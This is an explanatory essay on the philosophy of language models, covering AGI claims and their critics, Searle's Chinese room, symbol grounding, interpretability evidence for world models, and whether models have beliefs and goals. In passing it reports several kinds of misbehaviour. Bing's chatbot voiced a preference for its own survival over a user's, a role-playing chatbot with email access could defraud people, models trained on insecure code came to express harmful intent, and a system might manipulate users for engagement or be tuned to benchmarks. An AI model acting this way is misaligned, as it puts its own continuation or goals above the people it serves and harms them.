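In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models altogether. He argues that intelligence is the best explanation we have for clever behaviour in people because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces it. For language models, he says, statistical optimisation of token prediction is already a sufficient explanation. Establishing general intelligence in a machine would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain. In an Italian essay on the letter, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious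 in principle.

It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, since whatever a program does follows from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. The condition would also imply that if neuroscientists one day traced every step from the eye to the spoken word, they would have disproved human intelligence. We would instead say they had explained it.

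Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes what pretraining rewarded but not how a model finds a proof, just as "survival and reproduction" describes what evolution rewarded but not how an eye focuses. Leon Bergen, whom Johnson quotes, says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### Statistical approximation

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the other letter to *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues mistake an ever better statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust competence in new situations, but that people have since weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks,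 the standard tests used to compare models. Developers often train models on those tests or on very similar material.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Chen and colleagues compare models' false answers with human errors of memory, but, as a contributor to Daily Nous noted, a philosophy professor can usually say which of her own answers might be wrong.

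The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives another example on his blog, in the discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He says models decide cases as law students do, by applying the written rules. Real judges are sometimes moved by policy or politics but leave that out of their opinions, so a model trained on the opinions has no record of their real reasons. One reader replied that this makes the models ignorant rather than unintelligent. That seems right, since a brilliant foreigner who had only read the opinions would make the same mistake.

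Overconfidence is harder to excuse, because judging well includes knowing when the evidence is too thin. But the word "approximation" is not very informative by itself, since a good approximation of the ability to solve new problems would solve most of them. The important question is where it fails. Some contributors to the discussion on Leiter Reports said that models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen. Another answered that interpolation is hard even to define for such systems, because training examples vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range they cover.

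Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise overall productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because firms can be slow to use a capable system.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

By February, language models had solved a few of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still dismiss these results. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed the solutions mainly to rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. A research paper that a contributor quoted on Leiter Reports included similar caveats about its own AI-generated solutions. It reported that several earlier "new" solutions had turned out to be in the literature already, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of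 the problems it covered.

Later results are much harder to dismiss. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomial formulas, had been found with Anthropic's model Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply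 waves can focus.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

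These results reach the superhuman level in at least one field, which is more than Chen and colleagues claimed in February. They also make it harder to apply Maudlin's remark that the credit for a table's answers belongs to whoever filled it in, because it is unclear who filled in the answer to a problem that no human had solved. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge deserves part of the credit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a vital step near the end. That sounds like collaboration, and when a paper has two authors, people don't usually conclude that only one of them is intelligent.

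However, nobody has a version of the proof that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not easily whether an explanation helps anyone understand it.

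### Work without an answer key

The same contrast appears in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them, as schools coach pupils for an exam. The Epoch tasks required models to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues' work. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

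In November, Hong (2026) published results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

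Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the real work. This mismatch clearly illustrates Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they kept improving rapidly at coding.

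In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. One explanation is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can mark thousands of attempts at once, and no program can assess whether a research question was worth asking.

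Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that these tasks can still be used for training, though checking them takes longer, and that skills models learn on checkable problems carry over to others. He allows that a few abilities, including research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly. Epoch's scores give him some support, since the top average rose from 65 per cent in October to about 82 in November. If he is right, the gap seen in the models of 2026 is not permanent.

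### What each side can make of the uneven profile

A defender of Chen and colleagues can point out that Epoch's test is demanding. Most adults would also fail to meet a research group's standard in graphic design, data analysis and project planning, and nobody would deny them general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. Like Legg and Hutter, it ties general intelligence to the range of goals a system can achieve, but it denies that this is a single capacity that a system has more or less of. Current models fit this description well. The management scholar Ethan Mollick sets a stricter standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asks whether a model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he answers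 "almost" for Fable 5.2.

A critic can use the same profile to attack the original inference. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about artificial general intelligence has largely ignored this research. The correlation allows us to judge people from small samples of what they do. An employer who hires a brilliant mathematician can reasonably expect her to recognise the main finding in a report, but a model can prove a famous conjecture and still miss the main finding. The model's behaviour is still evidence of ability, but each success supports a narrower conclusion than it would in a person.

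The critic can also explain the profile without appealing to general ability, since models are best where automatic checking lets developers train them most heavily. This fits Chollet's argument that developers can produce skill through enough practice. The defender would expect training in mathematics and coding to improve quite different kinds of work too. Researchers could test this by training a model only on checkable problems and having people grade its open-ended work before and after. A large improvement would favour general ability, while a need for separate training on each new kind of task would suggest a collection of separately trained skills.

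## Can a system trained on text understand what it says?

Some critics would keep their view whatever the result of that experiment. They hold that a system that has only handled text can reach any level of skill without understanding a word of it. Their best-known argument predates ChatGPT by more than forty years.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this, and the program could give the same sort of answer. Its makers claimed that it understood the stories.

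The American philosopher John Searle disagreed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses a rule book in English to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his replies look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions.

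His target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The argument has three steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

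Searle argued that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (meaning). He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough for thought.

The most common response is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

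The philosopher David Cole found a gap in this answer. If somebody asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, with different memories and opinions, and memorising the rules would only put two minds in one head. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't prove that nobody understands it. But Cole's point doesn't establish that the second mind exists, which is why Searle complained that the appeal to the whole system "begs the question".

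Other critics argued that a computer would understand Chinese if it simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland did not trust this intuition. They imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no glow, and wrongly concluding that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. They also pointed out that a whole brain can understand English even though no single neuron does.

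The Churchlands thought Searle was right about rule-based programs like Yale's and wrong about neural networks. But Searle meant his argument to apply to every program, and a person could in principle do a network's arithmetic with a pencil. If a model used 100 billion weights for each token and Searle did one multiplication a second, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. That is a reason not to put much faith in anyone's hunch about whether such a room would understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

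### The dictionary, the octopus and the parrot

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad's premises are that words get their meaning from a connection to what they are about, and that definitions connect words only to other words. A system with nothing but words would therefore not understand the text it produces, even if its readers do.

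Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, applied this to ChatGPT. He doesn't claim that every word needs a direct connection to the thing it refers to. By his group's calculation, someone who already knew about 1,000 words could learn all the others in a dictionary from definitions. But that person must have learned the first 1,000 another way, for instance by recognising and handling apples. A correspondent objected that blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replied that blind people can make sense of what they hear because they have direct experience of other things, and that a chatbot has no direct experience of anything.

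In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the castaways. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has seen only the words, so in their view it could not have learned the meaning.

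They also predicted that the octopus might go undetected in small talk but would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. They therefore consider an octopus that is never detected. Most people will still feel that its messages mean nothing to it, but the story no longer includes a failure that needs explaining.

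The term "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training text, according to how likely the combinations are, "without any reference to meaning". They were making one claim about meaning and another about how the model works, and the second can be tested.

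Early tests gave some support to the idea that models stitch together text they have seen. Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, describes a 2024 study in which models were good at calculating (9/5)x + 32 but bad at (7/5)x + 31. The formulas are equally difficult, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the web. Someone who understood multiplication and addition would have managed both, so those models were probably relying on familiarity. Much stronger models have since solved problems whose answers had not appeared anywhere, which is hard to explain as stitching. Finding out what they do instead requires examining how they work internally.

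### Can relations between words be enough?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected Harnad's first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, that is, how the concept relates to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means is largely knowing that an aunt is a woman with a niece or nephew, and that her child is their cousin. "Unicorn" has a meaning although no unicorns exist to point at. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Piantadosi and Hill thought these vectors could capture conceptual roles.

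There is good evidence that the vectors capture something about the world's structure. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with their codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. GPT-3 then produced good codes for colours it had not seen in the examples. Other researchers compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple mathematical mapping could translate between the two kinds of vector, and the match improved as the models got larger.

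A well-known weakness of relying on structure alone is that the same structure can fit more than one world. Suppose you had a table of the distances between all the towns in a country, with the names removed. You could draw an accurate map, but you couldn't tell whether it was a mirror image, and the table would fit a second country with the same layout equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general objection that many coherent networks of concepts are possible, and something has to pick out the one that belongs to our world. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

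### How training might tie words to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model trained only on text can still have internal states that are about things outside it. They set two conditions for this, drawing on philosophical theories of how brain states represent the world.

For an internal state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A language model gets this information secondhand, from the writing of people who have dealt with the world. That need not prevent its states from being about the world, since people who have only read about enriched uranium can still think about it.

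To represent something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution or learning must have selected the state for that information. The second condition is needed because a representation can be wrong, and smoke carries information about a fire without being able to be wrong about it. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex evolved to respond to edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

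Pretraining rewards a model for matching text rather than the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look to human feedback for a standard by which the model can be wrong about the world. Raters are supposed to reward true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. This training will therefore preserve internal states that help produce true answers, and it will do so because those states carry information about the world.

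The raters are the weak point, because if they all believe the myth about the Great Wall, it is debatable whether the surviving states track the wall or the raters' opinions. Training on checked answers avoids this problem mostly for mathematics and software, rather than for everyday things such as apples and rain.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link between representations and things is the right thing to ask about, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary on the Brains Blog objected that a thermometer also tracks temperature but understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they claim only that some states in a model are about things, and a state can be about something without understanding it, as the brain's edge detectors are about edges.

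*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves. It seems to remove an obstacle to saying that models understand. Harnad argued that models can't understand because their words have no connection to things. If an indirect connection is enough, that argument fails, but its failure doesn't show that models understand. Harnad replied that an indirect connection is not enough, because some words must connect to things directly.

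### Cameras and arms

Harnad allows that a language model in an autonomous robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself "would have a shot at it". Searle had already imagined a robot's camera signals reaching his locked room as more sheets of symbols, and said he would understand no more than before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that a camera or a body is enough, but for a different reason. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, connects vectors for words to vectors for pictures, but both are still representations inside the model. In a robotics project called SayCan, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure never affected the model's training, so the body contributed nothing to what the model's states were about.

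They are more impressed by a 2020 experiment in a simulated room. A program moved around, looked at unfamiliar objects and was told their names, such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then shuffled the objects, told the program to pick up a dax, and rewarded it for choosing correctly. To succeed, it had to connect the word to the right object.

Newer systems extend this to real rooms. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these on images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. For a robot like this, the word "apple" seems to connect to more than other words. Harnad sets a higher standard, a robot whose behaviour nobody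 could distinguish from a person's over a lifetime, and no robot comes close. But this standard concerns how much a robot can do, so engineers can make progress towards it.

### A board inside a network

Evidence from inside models bears most directly on whether they have world models. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can use to predict what would happen if things were different. Finding such a representation is a stricter test than the one Chen and colleagues use, which requires a system to make correct predictions. Ali Hasan noted on Daily Nous that their requirement leaves Searle's objection unanswered.

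Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of games, with each move written as the name of a square. They never showed it a board or the rules, but it learned to suggest legal moves almost without error.

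It might have done so by learning common sequences of moves. To test this, the researchers recorded the activity of the network's units after each move. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to guess from that activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got fewer than 2 per cent of squares wrong. A probe trained the same way on an untrained network of the same design got about a quarter wrong.

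A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also adjusted the network's activity until the probe read a particular disc as white instead of black, then let the network continue. Its suggested moves now fitted the altered position, even when no legal game could have led there. The network had therefore built a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves, although it had been trained only to predict the next symbol.

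### Rhymes, sums and spiders

Othello has a small board and fixed rules, but Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by breaking its internal activity into patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers gave a language model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Before the model had produced any of the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending with "habit". So a system that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

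They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of how they add. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons.

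Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identified, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The researchers could then list the words whose patterns were active at any moment, and swap one pattern for another.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Claude's internal pattern for it becomes active partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another test, they asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. Using the same replacement each time, the pattern for "China" in place of the one for "France", they changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

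This is close to what Piantadosi and Hill meant by a conceptual role, since one representation supports many inferences. It is also very hard to describe as stitching together phrases. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on another model. However, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic calls it imperfect.

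When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. In a related test, they replaced Claude's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it could still continue the passage in perfect Spanish. The parrot description thus fits part of the model quite well. Fluent text can come from processes that do very little reasoning, and readers can't always tell from the text alone which processes produced it.

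### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without learning what a scientist would want it to learn. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using the history of astronomy as a guide. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric rules. Isaac Newton explained them with a law that also covers tides and falling apples:

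F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them, while G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers trained a network on orbits from millions of simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it briefly to predict the force acting on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have done this well, but its answers were poor. The formulas the researchers found to fit those answers best were physically meaningless and differed from one set of solar systems to another. Three leading language models of 2025 did no better on a similar task, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times.

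When Vafa and colleagues had an Othello-trained model reconstruct the board, it sometimes got squares wrong, but the mistaken board could allow exactly the same next moves as the real one. A model trained to predict learns whatever is sufficient for prediction. In Othello that is most of the board, because legal moves depend on it, while for orbits a collection of local rules is enough. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a model has a world model of Othello, French geography or gravity, rather than whether language models have one in general. Preferably, they would test each with a task that the training didn't reward.

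### What Searle could still say

These experiments would not have troubled Searle. He could do every step of the spider calculation by hand, including swapping one pattern for another, and see only numbers. His argument applies to any program, so no discovery about what a particular program contains can count against it.

That immunity also means the argument can't be used to predict what a program will be able to do. The argument also leads to awkward cases, such as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about a patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one by one. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by remote control, following a program. Otto's behaviour never changes. If Searle is right, Otto must at some point stop understanding what he says, but it is hard to say when, or how Otto or anyone else would notice.

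In later work, Searle tied understanding closely to consciousness. If understanding requires a conscious experience of meaning, interpretability research can't yet establish whether a chatbot has it, and Anthropic says its results don't show that Claude can have experiences. If understanding means grasping what something is about well enough to work out what follows in new cases, the evidence supports a more definite answer. Claude's handling of spiders and France largely fits that definition, while the orbit model's handling of gravity does not. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract needs this second kind of understanding, and can look for it by changing a clause and seeing whether the advice changes as it should.

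## Do language models have beliefs and goals of their own?

A chatbot could understand a contract perfectly and still not care who wins the dispute over it. To find out whether it cares about anything, or believes what it writes, we need a way to tell when a system has beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett began with how people predict one another. If Maria wants milk and believes the shop closes at six, she will probably set off before six, and we can predict this without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett called this the intentional stance. You treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, work out what it would sensibly do, and check whether it does.

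The stance is often useful with chatbots. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of someone telling a colleague that ChatGPT knows her profession but thinks she wrote a paper nobody has heard of. This is a loose way of speaking, but it helps the colleague understand the rest of the conversation.

Some philosophers accept interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts and explains its behaviour well, on the assumption that it is rational. Lederman and Mahowald note that people meet this condition and apples do not. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls a belief attributed in this way a "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether it is a real belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap".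 Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map of the flat.

Congdon objects that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would then quasi-desire to know more about its users, even though it seems different in kind from a current model. But attributing curiosity to ELIZA is of little use, because its few rules predict its replies better. Nobody can predict from billions of weights how a coding assistant will fix a bug, but we can predict quite well which file it will open next if we say it thinks the bug is in the login page.

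### A mouse on ice

A goal can predict a system's behavior even if the system doesn't have that goal. A rock that blocks a pipe, for example, may stop the water as well as if it wanted to. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock, which would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

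Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It goes the way it steers 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse steers right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Steering left gives it only 0.30, so it steers right. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will steer left to end up on the right. If it keeps steering right, it was probably never doing so to get the cheese.

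The thermostat with the rewired heating fails this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but not the trained network, because its policy no longer changes.

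A chatbot is harder to classify because it can adapt to what it reads without a change to its weights. Suppose a program unlocks a door when the chatbot writes "open" and locks it when the chatbot writes "shut". If a user explains that someone has swapped the wires and asks it to let a visitor in, a current chatbot would almost certainly write "shut". Strictly, its rule for turning text into replies hasn't changed, but neither has a driver's general way of choosing routes when she hears that a bridge is closed and takes the tunnel.

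The chatbot needed somebody to tell it about the wires, but a coding agent can discover such things for itself. If the command for running tests checks an old copy of the program, the agent's repairs won't change the test results. A good agent will investigate, find the old copy and test the right one. It therefore meets the definition as far as its means are concerned, at least within a task, and the definition applies regardless of who chose the goal.

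### Playing a part

A chatbot might also behave as if it had goals because it is playing a character who has them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that developers can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by giving it the opening of a script. This opening contains a description of a helpful assistant, which the user never sees, followed by some sample dialogue. The model continues the script, and the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say.

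The game of twenty questions shows how this differs from an ordinary actor's performance. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, while the model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think models do the same with characters, maintaining many possible ones and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. They point out that a model could easily commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes, and reasoning models can use their written working for this.

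The role-play account still allows for different kinds of falsehood. If a model's training ended before the 2022 World Cup and it says that France are the champions, it will repeat this however often the user regenerates the reply, much as an honest person would have in 2018. If it is making something up, its answer will tend to change each time. A model playing a crooked car dealer will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to one who knows only the age, so a user can expose the lies by playing both buyers.

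In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model can produce such a line without wanting anything, because its training text is full of characters who want to live. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no true voice of its own beneath the characters it plays.

The role-play account fits chat better than action. A killing on stage harms no one, but a chatbot that plays a swindler and has access to email can take real money from its victim. Shanahan and colleagues accept that it then starts to look "a little moot" whether the chatbot is really acting for itself or only playing the part.

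### The Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said it was unclear how well their account would fit models after further training. Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it still fits well. They think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

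Marks and colleagues support their view with cases in which training had unintended effects. When researchers trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The same training had no such effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code. In another case, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to give the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give such answers. A programmer who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, one who writes insecure code on request is being helpful, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

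They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

A view between these is less dramatic and perhaps more likely: the system as a whole might pursue a goal, such as engagement, that none of its characters has. If a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking, for example, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored.

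Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play without human characters to copy, as it did when networks learned chess and Go from scratch. Heavier post-training might therefore give language models goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that this happened during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could.

### Philosophers who drop the "quasi"

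In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. They find strong evidence, including the Othello experiments, that models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether models are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require.

Representation isn't enough for a model to have beliefs and desires, because these explain action only in combination. A woman carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sun and want shade. To find out which, we have to watch her in other weather. A model would have to behave consistently enough across many situations that one set of beliefs and desires could explain what it does.

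Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to accept a smaller share as the responder after it had played the proposer. This suggests some ability to adjust a strategy, though Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard such evidence as decisive.

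Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. The objection is that a model may be unable to change its mind because its weights stay fixed after training. They reply that models do respond to corrections within a conversation. Models lose these changes when the conversation ends, but they note that people forget things too.

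In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires. Millière and Buckner summarise the argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). People say, and mean literally, that ChatGPT answered their question, and they are usually good at recognising an answer. But something can answer a question only if it has beliefs about the question and intends to answer it. Anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answered is therefore also justified in saying that it has those beliefs and intentions.

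People also say that a satnav told them to turn left, without concluding that it has intentions. A defender could reply that people can ask a chatbot why it said something, or talk it out of a mistake, and can't do either with a satnav. That is a reasonable distinction, but the argument then depends much more on what chatbots can do than on how people talk about them.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares several theories of belief and desire and concludes that many of them apply to systems of this kind, which it calls language agents. The main doubt comes from theories that require a system's inner organisation to resemble a human's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) accepts everyday talk of models' knowledge, beliefs and desires, as long as these words don't imply too much, but recommends more caution with other mental states.

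The most persuasive position is that belief is a matter of degree. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* points out that a simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that it becomes appropriate to speak of belief more literally as systems gain ways to check the world. A coding agent that expects to find a file can list the folder, find the file missing and change its plan. Its expectation then plays much of the role that a belief plays in a person.

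### Which thing would have the beliefs?

If someone in Lima and someone in Oslo are both talking to Claude, are they talking to the same thing? Chalmers considers several candidates for what a user talks to, and other philosophers add the character as another candidate.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | Stored numbers do nothing until a computer runs them |
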